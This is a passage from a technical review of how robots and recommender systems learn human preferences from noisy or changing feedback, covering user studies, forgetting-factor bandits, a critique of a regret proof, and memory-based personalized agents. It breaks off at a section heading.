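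When people behaved as expected, StROL learned significantly better than the existing methods. These included Losey and colleagues' single-weight update and a method that ignored pushes that didn't fit any known feature. With more noise and bias, StROL kept its advantage in the arm simulation, but in the highway simulation it was no longer significantly better than most of the other methods. With the wrong prior, it did about as well as the existing methods in both simulations. Mehta and colleagues write that StROL does better than the alternatives when the prior is accurate but the model of the person is not, a claim that only the arm results support.

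In a user study, 12 people physically corrected a real robot arm as it carried a cup past a plate and a pitcher. Each person taught it three tasks with StROL and with two existing methods. With StROL, people spent significantly less time correcting the arm, the path it learned was significantly closer to the ideal one, and people found it more intuitive to teach. With the other methods, some people spent a long time correcting the arm without much success, and others gave up after a few attempts.

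However, the main tests combined all three tasks, two of which were in the prior, so they don't show whether StROL had a significant advantage on the unexpected task alone. The robot also demonstrated the ideal path before each task, so people were teaching an assigned preference instead of their own.

A designer using StROL supplies the features, an initial learning rule, a prior, a model of how people err and a limit on the strength of the correction to that rule. Mehta and colleagues found that the prior and the model of the person aren't strictly necessary, but that accurate ones improve the results. The limit matters because a correction that is too weak has little effect, while one that is too strong pulls the robot's estimate of every user toward the preferences the designer expected. Suppose the prior includes people who want the cup far from the laptop and people who don't care.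 A user who wants a moderate distance may find that the arm keeps moving to one extreme or the other, because the robot can't easily tell this user from someone with a common preference who is bad at correcting the arm. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend a weaker correction when the designer lacks a reliable prior or model of the person.

### Ignoring a share of the answers

Comparison queries allow a simpler way to tolerate wrong answers. Some algorithms discard every set of weights that disagrees with any answer, so a single wrong answer can permanently remove the true weights. *RoDiF* (2026) avoids this by letting each candidate disagree with a limited share of the answers. With three answers, it might keep every candidate that agrees with at least two, so one mistake doesn't remove the right one. It applies this rule to the settings of a neural network that generates the robot's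 movements, without first learning a reward function.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) tested a related method on simulated control and robot tasks with up to 30% false answers. The method performed about as well as a standard one when every answer was correct, and its performance dropped only slightly when many were false.

*RoDiF* can ignore some of a person's answers, up to a percentage its designer sets in advance. If more answers than that are wrong, the algorithm can remove the true weights. A higher limit reduces this risk but leaves more candidate weights to choose from. Bias makes the limit harder to set because biased answers tend to be consistent with each other. Suppose a user overestimates small risks, and this changes 4 of their 20 answers. An algorithm that can ignore 20% of the answers will keep the user's true weights. But it will also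 keep weights that greatly exaggerate how much the user hates spills, and these may fit all 20 answers.

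## Evidence that preferences about robots change over time

People who use a robot several times often choose differently later on. Their tastes may have changed, but they may instead have learned something about the robot, faced a different situation, or, if they gave ratings, started using the scale differently. Few studies follow the same people over several sessions, and those that do can usually rule out only one or two of these other explanations.

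### Letting the robot do the talking

Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, had six people with little or no sight walk through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot once a week for three weeks. When something blocked the way, they could speak up themselves or press a button to make the robot ask people to move or ask for help. Actors caused some of the blockages and ordinary visitors caused others. Combining the paper's percentages with its counts of obstacle alerts shows how often each person left the talking to the robot:

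| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 21 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| Woman, 66 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 25 of 27 |
| Man, 69 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Woman, 18 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 8 |
| Man, 54 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Woman, 24 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 11 |

Three of the six relied on the robot from the first week onward. For the 54-year-old man and the 24-year-old woman, behavior in the first week poorly predicted behavior in the third. Participants also agreed more strongly over time that it was better for the robot to ask (p < 0.002 for both kinds of request). Their actions changed as well as their ratings, so a change in how they used the rating scale can't fully explain the results.

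A change in the situation could explain more. The staged obstacle was a foam block in the first week, two suitcases in the second and a baby stroller in the third. The second session also took place on another floor. The crowds varied too. The 66-year-old woman received 10 obstacle alerts in the first week and 47 in the third. The 21-year-old man said at first that he saw no need to rely on the robot for something he could do himself. He used it in the second week because his voice didn't carry over the noise, then mostly went back to speaking for himself. He may have preferred all along to do the asking whenever people could hear him.

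It is at least as plausible that these participants all wanted the same thing in every session and learned a better way to get it. The 66-year-old said that people hadn't seemed to hear her at first, but that they paid attention to the robot. She also worked out that the robot was looking for a way through when it edged back and forth, so she waited. The 24-year-old was so used to asking people to move that she hadn't thought of using the robot in the first week.

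People may also keep making the same choice without having a settled taste. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) argues that if people learn their tastes through experience, they will never learn their preferences for some goods, because trying something new has a downside. The 18-year-old, who found it hard to call out to strangers, let the robot speak every time, so outside the training exercises she never found out how well her own voice would have worked.

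### More experience of the same robots

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) reports an older, much more tightly controlled online experiment, in which 196 people moved a figure around a screen to complete tasks with three virtual robots. One robot kept to its original plan unless it became unworkable. Another made a new plan each time the person reached a goal. The third predicted the person's next goal while they were still on the way to it. After every nine of the 45 trials, participants chose the robot they most liked working with.

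The preference for the predictive robot grew over the trials. The researchers modeled the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that a person chooses a given robot. These fell by 0.022 per trial for the robot used as the baseline. The trend for the predictive robot was 0.036 higher (the interaction between trial number and robot, p < 0.01), so its log-odds rose by 0.014 per trial. Over the 36 trials between the first answer and the last, that multiplies the odds by about 1.65. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing the predictive robot at first would have a 62% chance at the end.

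Participants made choices instead of giving ratings, and the researchers randomised the order of the robots and the task layouts, so neither the rating scale nor the situation explains the trend. But learning could easily explain it. When participants first answered, they had completed only three trials with each robot and had to judge the robots by their experience so far. They also earned a bonus for finishing quickly, and the predictive robot saved 0.5 to 0.7 seconds per trial compared with the next best. A person who only wanted to finish quickly would have chosen the predictive robot more reliably as they learned to tell the robots apart. In the noisily rational model, this corresponds to a rise in b with no change in the weights.

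### When the novelty wears off

People also behave differently toward a robot simply because it is new to them. Researchers call this the novelty effect, and it fades as people get used to the robot.

*RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12 days of service by a talking robot barista in a university building. The robot took 148 orders from 108 customers, 15 of whom came back at least once. It responded to a median of 6 remarks per order on first visits and 0.5 on return visits. It had at least one remark to respond to in 84% of first visits and half of return visits.

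This looks like fading novelty, but there are other possible reasons for the drop. The figures for first visits include 93 people who never came back, and regulars may have been less talkative from the start. Three people made 22 of the 40 return visits. On some days the robot made small talk, while on others it kept to the order and ignored remarks that didn't seem meant for it. All of the last week's data came from days without small talk. The robot also recognised the customer on only 16 of the 40 return visits, so on most of those visits it greeted the customer as a stranger.

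Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, saw a similar decline with a coffee robot that didn't talk. They had programmed it to make occasional mistakes. Of the seven people who used it more than once, five stopped filming it, and three lost interest and did things like walk away or look at their phones. Three reacted when a step that had failed before went right, with comments such as "oh it worked this time". Like the trainers of the virtual dog, they were judging an action against the robot's past behaviour. A robot that learned from smiles and thumbs-up gestures might therefore get more of them for recovering from a failure than for never failing.

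This doesn't mean people liked the coffee any less, but a robot that treats attention or conversation as approval will overestimate its user's enthusiasm in the first week and then mistake familiarity for a change in taste.

The novelty effect may also explain a mixed result in *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (Xu, van der Horst et al., 2025). Sixty-six people played a guessing game with a small, childlike robot twice, a week apart. After each game, the robot asked them to walk around during a five-minute break. The researchers had hoped a second session would strengthen people's relationship with the robot, but it barely did. Average closeness went from 4.65 to 4.61 out of 7, and companionship from 8.24 to 8.22 out of 10. Only the average rating on a slider from "complete stranger" to "close friend" rose, from 48 to 53 out of 100.

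Attachment to the robot fell from 4.33 to 4.04 out of 7. The researchers tested only for an increase, so they reported a p-value of 0.99, but a two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.002. Behaviour changed more than attachment did. People spent 59 seconds less on their feet in the second session (p = 0.001), and the number who never stood up rose from 5 to 18.

The change in behaviour is unlikely to be due to a new situation, since the game, the room and the request were nearly the same both times, or to a different use of a rating scale, since people were standing up rather than giving ratings. Xu and colleagues suggest that the novelty had worn off, that people had noticed the robot didn't respond to what they did, or that they no longer felt they had to be polite. People would not have wanted exercise any less in any of these cases, but a robot coach that inferred their preferences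 from their compliance would conclude that they did.

### Exoskeletons and home robots

Exoskeletons, motorised braces that help the wearer move, suit repeated measurement because wearers can express a preference as a setting, such as the amount of assistance. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, measured the preferences of people walking with a powered brace on each ankle, including how repeatable these preferences were and how they changed with walking speed and experience of the device. According to the University of Michigan (2022), first-time users came to prefer more assistance as they gained experience, and experienced users preferred much more than beginners. The gap between the two groups suggests that the change is more than a first-day reaction, although experienced users may also differ from beginners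 in other ways.

Measuring repeatability lets researchers compare a change in preference with the wearer's ordinary inconsistency. But the wearer's body was probably adapting. A strong push at the ankle may feel disruptive to someone who hasn't learned to walk with it, and helpful to the same person later. Whether this counts as a change in taste depends on whether the reward function weights the strength of the push or how it feels.

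*The impact of gait pattern personalization*, a pilot study of another walking exoskeleton, illustrates how adaptation can be mistaken for a preference. Participants found the last trial more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever walking pattern the exoskeleton imposed. Their ratings did not differ significantly between personalised and standard patterns. If everyone had tried the personalised pattern last, they would probably have rated it higher than the standard one.

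People's choices seem fairly stable within a session. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* (2021) reports that wearers could consistently identify their preferred value when they had only one setting to adjust. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) found that most participants consistently chose their preferred assistance over a slightly altered version.

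Preferences also depend on the situation, as Baek, Park and Kim (2026) found in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*. They collected preferences from nine healthy adults, for ankle assistance at different walking speeds and for elbow assistance with different loads and amounts of fatiguing exercise. A person's preferences tended to be more alike in similar conditions. Their model uses this to share answers between conditions:

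relevance of an earlier answer = similarity of the settings × similarity of the conditions

Each similarity falls along a bell curve as the difference grows. In the simulations, conditions ranged from 0 to 1. For the same setting, the assumed correlation was 0.88 between conditions 0.25 apart, but only 0.14 between conditions 0 and 1.

The researchers also tested the model using only five of each person's trials per condition. For the ankle, its estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with estimates from the person's full data, compared with 0.64 for a model that learned each condition separately. For the elbow, the figures were 0.53 and 0.48. In simulations where preferences in different conditions had little in common, sharing answers across conditions made the estimates worse. The fatigue condition is the most important for the question of drift, because a robot that doesn't track fatigue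 could mistake a tired wearer's choice of a different setting for a change in taste within an afternoon.

Much less evidence comes from homes. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), care providers teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a research house. Because the tasks differ on each visit, and participants invent their own on the third, the study can show how people improve as teachers but not whether their preferences about a particular task have changed. *Beyond Companionship* (2025), on robotic pets for older adults, points out that short demonstrations capture first impressions but can't show whether a pet becomes a lasting part of everyday life. Hata and colleagues add that most evaluations of navigation aids last only a few hours. Claims about how preferences drift over months in a household are therefore mostly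 guesses from much shorter studies.

### The same comics in a different order

The most direct test of whether preferences stay fixed comes from outside robotics. Recommendation software often treats choosing what to show next as a bandit problem, in which it repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and can learn about an option only by trying it. Standard methods assume that each option's average reward never changes. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 78 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Everyone read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated their enjoyment of each comic from 1 to 9.

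The researchers randomly assigned the order. For 40 readers, the series rotated, so that no two comics in a row came from the same one. The other 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. If enjoyment didn't depend on what a reader had already seen, the two groups should have given each series about the same average rating. The table shows how much higher the average was in the rotating order:

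| Series | All readers | Daily comic readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gags | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Conservative politics | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Liberal politics | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |

For all readers together, the researchers found significant differences for the family series and both political ones, in a session of less than 30 minutes. They used a significance threshold of 10%, corrected for the five tests. At the more usual 5%, only the differences for the political series would be significant.

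Even these results are probably less certain than they look. The paper describes a test that shuffles whole readers between the groups, but its p-values are close to those from treating each reader's ten ratings of a series as independent, which they are not, because some people rate everything generously. Over all 50 comics, readers gave an average total of 316.5 points in the rotating order and 301.6 in the other, while individual totals mostly ranged from about 200 to 425. With around 40 people in each group, a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance.

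The evidence that the order had an effect is stronger for the less frequent readers. Their gap was larger and widened during the session, as expected if the order was affecting them. Among daily readers, the gap was roughly constant. A gap present from the start may just reflect who happened to be in each group, and these groups had only 17 and 16 people.

Everyone read the same comics, so the material can't explain the differences. The way readers use the rating scale still could, because a reader may score a comic by comparing it with the previous few. Tiredness could too, because in the grouped order each series came at only one stage of the session, and people reached the last one after reading 40 comics. Boredom with a series would be a real change in what someone wants to read next, but it might be gone by the following day. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that enjoyment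 depends on what came before, but none about lasting changes in taste.

### Separating drift from inconsistency

To isolate preference drift, a study would ask the same person the same comparison queries in the same situation, several times within each session and again in later sessions. The repeats within a session would measure how often people contradict themselves when their preferences have had little time to change. Contradictions between sessions would be evidence of drift only if they were more frequent than contradictions within a session.

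Suppose someone picks the detour with probability p in one session and q in another, and each answer is independent. Two answers from the first session disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One answer from each session disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two within-session rates from the between-session rate gives:

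excess disagreement = (p − q)²

If a user picks the detour 88% of the time in March and 27% in April, two answers from the same month disagree 21% of the time in March and 39% in April, an average of 30%. Two answers from different months disagree 67% of the time. The difference between these rates is 37 percentage points, or 0.37, which is the square of 0.61, the change in the probability of picking the detour. If that probability had stayed at 88%, the difference would be zero, no matter how many individual answers had flipped.

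People often contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. In the study of robot-arm videos described earlier, participants with the plain interface changed their answer on 21% of repeated pairs. The students choosing between a warehouse robot and a human worker did so 28% of the time. So if a fifth of a user's answers to a household robot have reversed since last month, the user's preferences may not have changed at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21% to 30%, researchers would need about 370 repeated pairs within sessions and as many between sessions, even if all the answers were independent, so they would have to pool data from many people. Pooling the excess reversals between sessions works better than comparing group averages in one respect, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average but not in the excess, which depends on their squares.

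People may also remember an earlier answer and repeat it, which would make them look too consistent. At the end of the comics experiment, readers were right about 90% of the time about whether they had seen a particular comic, but only 58% to 77% of the time, depending on how the comics had been chosen, about whether they had rated one at least 5. So people forget their opinions faster than they forget the items, but spacing out the repeated questions and swapping the positions of the two options would still help. The poor memory for ratings is also a reason to repeat the original question instead of asking people whether their preferences have changed.

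To rule out the other explanations, the researchers would need to keep conditions such as load, speed and crowding the same, and let people practise until their answers settled. A second group could answer the questions on the same days without using the robot between sessions, to separate the effect of experience from that of time. The researchers could also ask people at every session what they expect the robot to do, such as how likely the arm is to hit the laptop. If the answers to the comparison queries changed but these expectations did not, a change in taste would become the most likely explanation.

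## Following a changing preference by giving old answers less weight

A robot can follow a changing preference by giving each answer less weight as it ages. The method doesn't require knowing when or why the preference changed. It has worked well in simulations, but it makes the robot less accurate about people whose preferences haven't changed. In the two studies that tried it with real users, it is not clear that anyone's preferences changed.

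### How old answers lose weight

*Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization* (2024) describes an algorithm called discounted preference bandits. It learns the weights of a reward function from comparison queries, using the noisily rational model with b set to 1. Each round, it looks for the weights that minimise:

misfit = sum over all answers of [γ^age × −log P(answer)] + (λ / 2) × (sum of the squared weights)

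P(answer) is the probability the model assigns to the person's answer, and age is the number of rounds since they gave it. The constant γ is the forgetting factor. The researchers call it a discount factor, but it applies to the age of an answer, not the delay before a reward. If γ is 1, every answer counts equally, as in the standard method. The last term keeps the weights from becoming very large.

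With a forgetting factor of 0.9, an answer that is ten rounds old counts 0.9^10, or about 0.35, times as much as a new one. A long history of answers counts as much as ten new ones. If the person's preference suddenly switches, then after n more rounds the old answers together count 10 × 0.9^n and the new ones count 10 × (1 − 0.9^n). The new answers therefore outweigh the old ones from the seventh round on.

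Suppose the user from the earlier example picks the detour 100 times, then always picks the direct path. Each detour multiplies the odds that the user is "careful" rather than "hurried" by 3.3, and each direct path divides them by 6.1. Without forgetting, the robot needs 66 direct picks before it assigns "hurried" the higher probability. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it needs five. It would need seven if a direct pick were only as strong evidence as a detour. After 1,000 detours, the robot without forgetting would need more than 600 direct picks, while the robot with forgetting would still need five.

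The price is a noisier estimate when nothing changes. Suppose the robot keeps asking the same question and the user always has an 88% chance of picking the detour. The robot's estimate of that percentage stops improving once the oldest answers have faded:

| Forgetting factor | Rounds until new answers outweigh old ones | Number of equally weighted answers that would be as accurate | Typical error in the 88% |
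|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 19 | 7.5 points |
| 0.95 | 14 | 39 | 5.2 points |
| 0.99 | 69 | 199 | 2.3 points |

Without forgetting, the typical error is 1 point after 1,000 answers and keeps falling.

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proved that no algorithm for bandit problems can avoid this trade-off entirely. If an algorithm's regret over T rounds grows only as log T when the rewards stay the same, its regret when they change must be at least of the order of T / log T. For 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9 and T / log T is about 1,100. An algorithm that does extremely well with users whose preferences are stable rarely tries options that have given poor results, so it is slow to discover that one of them has become good.

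The forgetting factor also reduces the weight of old answers with each round of questions, however much time passes between rounds. A robot that asks 20 questions in one afternoon forgets most of what it knew that morning, but it would forget nothing over a year without questions. If a designer expects preferences to change as time passes, the weights would have to depend on the dates of the answers instead.

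### Which questions the robot asks

Discounted preference bandits score every possible comparison query and ask the ones with the highest scores:

score = size of the estimated reward gap + α × uncertainty about the gap

The number α sets how much the robot values learning. Forgetting raises the robot's uncertainty about features it hasn't asked about recently. Suppose the robot asks about laptop clearance every round until its uncertainty about that feature's weight settles at 0.30, where 1 is complete ignorance. If it then asks only about other features for 20 rounds, with a forgetting factor of 0.9 and λ set to 1, the uncertainty rises to 0.67. The robot therefore returns to questions it asked long ago and can find out whether the answers have changed.

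The researchers favour large gaps because they want to show people behaviour they will like, and because such questions should be easy to answer. The first reason is less convincing, because the pair with the largest gap consists of the best trajectory and the worst one, so half of what the user watches may be terrible. A large gap also means that the robot learns little from the expected answer. If the estimated gap is 5, the model already gives that answer a probability of 99%. But an unexpected answer is strong evidence that something has changed, so easy questions may suit a robot that is trying to detect changes in preference.

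### What the regret bound guarantees

The researchers also prove a limit on regret. They define regret by the questions: it is low when the robot asks about pairs with nearly the largest possible gap. It does not directly measure whether the robot carries the cup as the user wants. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the stated limit is:

total regret ≤ B × √(d × T)

Here B is the number of times the preference changes, d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. The average regret per round shrinks toward zero only if the number of changes grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, for example, the preference would have to change far fewer than 100 times.

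The formula can't be right as written, because it gives no regret for a user who never changes, even though the robot starts out knowing nothing. Replacing B with B + 1 would fix that. The proof in the appendix has a more serious problem. It adds the regret from recovering after each change to the regret from being uncertain the rest of the time. Because the robot keeps forgetting and has to relearn, the regret from uncertainty includes the term d × T × ln(1/γ). This term appears in one line of the proof and is missing from the next, with no explanation. The proof sets the forgetting factor γ to 1 − 1/√(d × T), which makes the term about √(d × T), so it grows with time and cannot be ignored.

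The proof builds on *Algorithms for Non-Stationary Generalized Linear Bandits* (Russac, Cappé and Garivier, 2020), which keeps the corresponding term. Its limit on regret grows as d^(2/3) × B^(1/3) × T^(2/3) if the designer knows the number of changes in advance and sets the forgetting factor accordingly, and as d^(2/3) × B × T^(2/3) otherwise. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (Russac, Faury and colleagues, 2020) also keeps the term. It proves a limit that grows with √(B × T), but only by assuming that the best option always beats every other by some minimum margin, which a robot arm choosing among thousands of similar paths can't count on.

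Putting the missing term back into the proof for discounted preference bandits adds about (d × T)^(3/4) to the limit on regret. The condition on the number of changes stays the same, but the robot improves more slowly than the paper states. For a user whose preferences rarely change, four times as many rounds would reduce average regret by only 29% under the corrected limit, compared with half under the stated one.

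A second gap is that these proofs assume the true weights are no larger than some known size, but the weights that best fit the answers may be larger. Faury, Russac and colleagues (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift*, found that earlier proofs had overlooked this and that the estimate often exceeded the limit in simulations with changing preferences. They add a step that moves the estimate back within the limit and keeps the guarantee. Discounted preference bandits restrict the size of the weights, but the proof uses an equation that holds only when the restriction has no effect.

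Faury and colleagues measure change by adding up how far the weights move, instead of counting the changes. A user who gets slightly more tired every round changes as often as possible but may not change much overall, so an algorithm tuned to the count would discount old answers far too quickly. Their limit for the general case grows as T^(4/5), which guarantees improvement more slowly but covers gradual drift.

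The limits describe the worst case over very long periods. They don't show that the algorithm works badly, and they are almost no use for predicting how it will do in experiments of a realistic size. In one of the researchers' simulations, with four features, nine changes and 390 rounds, the forgetting factor from the proof would be 0.975. With that factor, the recovery period assumed in the proof is about 145 rounds after each change, but the changes came 30 rounds apart.

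### Simulated users

That simulation covered three tasks: driving near another car, throwing a ball into a basket, and moving an object past a laptop with a robot arm. The simulated user's weights moved in small steps from one random set to another, then stayed fixed for the last 120 rounds. The researchers compared discounted preference bandits with six other ways of choosing questions, including random choice. Discounted preference bandits followed the changing weights faster in all three tasks, and the trajectory they rated best was closer to what the user wanted. They also did better in the driving task when the weights changed abruptly after 100 and 200 rounds.

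However, the other methods all assumed that preferences were fixed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the algorithm's advantage came from the way it chose questions and how much came from giving old answers less weight. Adding a forgetting factor to one of the other methods would have made the test fairer. The algorithm also had the lowest total regret, but this is less impressive because it was the only one designed to ask questions with large gaps.

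When the user's weights never changed, the algorithm learned about as fast as the best of the other methods and faster than the rest. Apparently, either discounting old answers slowed learning only slightly in a run of this length, or the choice of questions made up for the slowdown.

### A wine glass and faster answers

The researchers then tested the algorithm on nine men in their twenties and thirties, who compared the movements of a real robot arm carrying an object past a laptop. Halfway through, the researchers added a fragile object, such as a wine glass, to the scene. Participants agreed more strongly that the final behaviour matched what they wanted when the robot used discounted preference bandits than when it used a method without forgetting (p < 0.05). They also found the questions easier (p < 0.05).

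To check that preferences had changed, the researchers asked people during the session whether their ideal trajectory had changed. Agreement rose when the glass appeared. But a person who has always wanted to protect fragile things will also want a different path once there is a glass on the table, so this doesn't show that the preference changed. It is much more likely that only the situation did, since there is no reason to think that seeing a glass changed how much these men cared about breaking one.

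The robot could not have represented it that way, because none of its four features involved the glass. They were the height of the arm above the table, its distance from the laptop, its distance from the person and the length of the path. The robot could only learn to be careful around the glass by changing the weights on these features, for example by putting more weight on height. The reward function did change in that limited sense. If someone takes the glass away, a robot with a feature for the glass can go back to the old path immediately, but one that has forgotten the old answers has to ask again. The method of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, which learns the effects of context separately, seems better suited to this case.

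The experiment also had only eight iterations per method. If a user gives four answers before the glass appears and four after, a forgetting factor of 0.9 gives the later answers 60% of the total weight, compared with 50% without forgetting. The better ratings may therefore be due more to the choice of questions than to the forgetting.

In the other study, ten people compared throws in the ball simulation over 30 iterations while the researchers secretly timed their answers. The researchers expected people's preferences to change as they got used to the robot. People again rated discounted preference bandits higher on both questions (p < 0.001), and they answered faster as the session went on. The researchers took the faster answers as a sign that people were adapting to the robot. People may have been adapting, but they could also have answered faster without any change in preference, because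 they had learned what to look for, had stopped looking carefully, or were getting easier questions. The study therefore shows that people liked the algorithm's results, but not that the algorithm followed a change in their preferences.

### Windows and change detection

A simpler method is a sliding window, in which the robot gives equal weight to the most recent answers and ignores the rest. For a stable user, a window of 19 answers is about as accurate as a forgetting factor of 0.9. After a switch, new answers outweigh old ones from the tenth round with the window and from the seventh with the forgetting factor. By the nineteenth round, the window contains no old answers, while with the forgetting factor they still make up 14% of the total weight. Russac, Cappé and Garivier found the same long-run limit on regret for both methods. In their simulation, which had three abrupt changes in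 6,000 rounds, both methods followed the changes closely, while a version without forgetting failed to recover even though the last 3,000 rounds were stable.

With change detection, the robot doesn't forget continually. It keeps every answer until the recent ones differ too much from what it predicts, then starts again. For instance, it might discard its history whenever a user who picks the detour 88% of the time picks the direct path three times in a row. With a stable user, this would happen by chance about once in 670 answers. If the user switched to picking the direct path 73% of the time, the robot would typically detect the change within about six answers, but if the new rate were only 30%, it would need about 50 on average. Change detection therefore works best for large, sudden changes, and may miss a gradual drift for a long time.

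A restart can also throw away answers that will be useful again. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys AI systems that adapt to new evidence without retraining. It treats windows, forgetting factors, change detection and memory as different ways of deciding which old evidence still applies. Run and Ding point out that evidence from an earlier situation becomes valid again if that situation returns, as it would for a user whose moods come and go. They also argue that researchers should report how quickly a system recovers after a change, because a good average score can hide a slow recovery.

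### Forgetting only what has changed

All of these methods forget everything at the same rate. A user who stops caring about the laptop probably still wants the cup upright, but a robot with a forgetting factor becomes less certain about both. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) introduces an algorithm that forgets selectively. It learns from ratings and tracks the usual size of its prediction errors for each user. When it makes an unusually large error, it becomes less certain about the combination of features involved, in proportion to the square of the error, and stays as certain as before about everything else. It then tries more options that would reduce the new uncertainty. If the robot is equally certain about four features and the user's preference changes for only one, forgetting uniformly creates four times as much uncertainty as necessary.

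They tested it on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. The ratings were real but the drift was not. After an initial training period, the researchers turned some users' ratings upside down, so that the best answer became the worst. With half of the users reversed, the average rating of the answers the algorithm chose, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

| Method | Average rating |
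|---|---|
| Selective forgetting | 0.641 |
| Same algorithm without the added uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Always choosing the option that looks best | 0.601 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| No learning after the change | 0.541 |

When no ratings were reversed, selective forgetting scored 0.681 and always choosing the best-looking option scored 0.684, so selective forgetting did only very slightly worse for stable users. When half of the users had their ratings reversed, a forgetting factor of 0.99 scored about 6 points lower than selective forgetting. A factor of 0.999 did about as well as the version without the added uncertainty.

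These results are less relevant to household robots than they seem. The algorithm is meant for partial changes in preference, but the test reversed all of a user's ratings, so someone who had wanted accurate, fluent answers now wanted inaccurate, clumsy ones. The change was partial only in that some users reversed and others didn't. The scores also come from ten passes through the same interactions, and a real person would not give every answer ten times. After one pass, selective forgetting did clearly better than always choosing the best-looking option only when 75% of users had reversed. With half reversed there was no significant difference, and with a quarter reversed it was 1.3 points behind. The sliding windows held between 200 and 1,000 interactions, apparently from all users together, which is less than one per person. Their poor scores are therefore weak evidence about how a window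 of one user's own answers would perform.

### Noticing the change in the first place

A robot can't follow a change in preference that its questions never reveal, no matter how it weighs old answers. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) shows this with software that summarises product reviews. The software keeps a weight for each of ten topics and chooses review sentences to match. The user scores each summary, and the software raises the weights of the topics in it if the score is higher than usual and reduces them if the score is lower. No weight can fall to zero, so a neglected topic can always recover.

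Roy and colleagues simulated a user whose interest moved gradually from one topic to another. The software's estimate lagged behind in every case because it could detect the change only from scores on summaries it had already shown. It recovered poorly when it always chose the highest-scoring sentences, because it kept showing the old favourite topic. Choosing partly at random worked better because the summaries sometimes included the new topic, and the good scores they received shifted the software's weights. The researchers also asked 61 people to judge summaries, and the participants preferred the ones tailored to a given scenario in 70% of comparisons. That study tested whether tailored summaries are useful, but it did not test whether the software can follow a real person's changing interests.

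Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, found a similar problem in an agent with an explicit memory. Their system, PAHF, stores preferences as short written notes, such as "favourite drink: Coke". If it has no relevant note, it asks before acting. If it acts and the user objects, it rewrites the note or adds a new one. The researchers tested it on 40 simulated users with household requests and 20 with shopping requests. The household users, and the shoppers when they answered questions, were language models playing a character. After the agent had learned each user's preferences, the researchers replaced them with new ones and let it learn again. It then faced new requests without any feedback:

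| Type of agent | Household, original preferences | Household, new preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Accepts corrections afterwards | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked beforehand ended up worse than one with no memory. It already had a note about the user's favourite drink, so it did not ask and kept bringing the wrong one. In the shopping tasks, it improved after the user's preferences changed, but less than the agents that accepted corrections.

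Written notes have two advantages over a forgetting factor. First, the agent can replace a note after one correction instead of waiting for new answers to outweigh old ones. Liang and colleagues prove that, in the simplest case, such an agent makes only about one mistake each time a preference changes. Second, a note can include a condition, such as "prefers tea when sleepy". A robot that had written down "lift the arm higher near a wine glass" would not need to forget the person's other preferences when the glass appeared, or relearn them when it was gone.

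But the proof assumes that a correction reveals the right action. Real users make mistakes, exaggerate and change their minds briefly, and an agent that rewrites its memory after every objection has no protection against this. It behaves like a robot with a forgetting factor close to zero, which relies almost entirely on the latest answer. Liang and colleagues tested their agent only on simulated users, so their results don't show how often a real person's careless remark would replace a correct note.

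## Models in which moods and boredom change the preference

A robot that uses a forgetting factor adapts to a new preference only after the person has given several answers that don't fit the old one. By then, an irritated driver may have calmed down. But some changes follow a pattern. For example, being cut off makes a driver impatient, and hearing the same song every morning makes it dull. A robot that learns the pattern can predict the change and adjust before the person gives any answers that don't fit the old preference. However, the designer has to guess what kind of pattern to look for, and there is little evidence so far that these guesses match how real people's preferences change.

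### A driver who gets cut off

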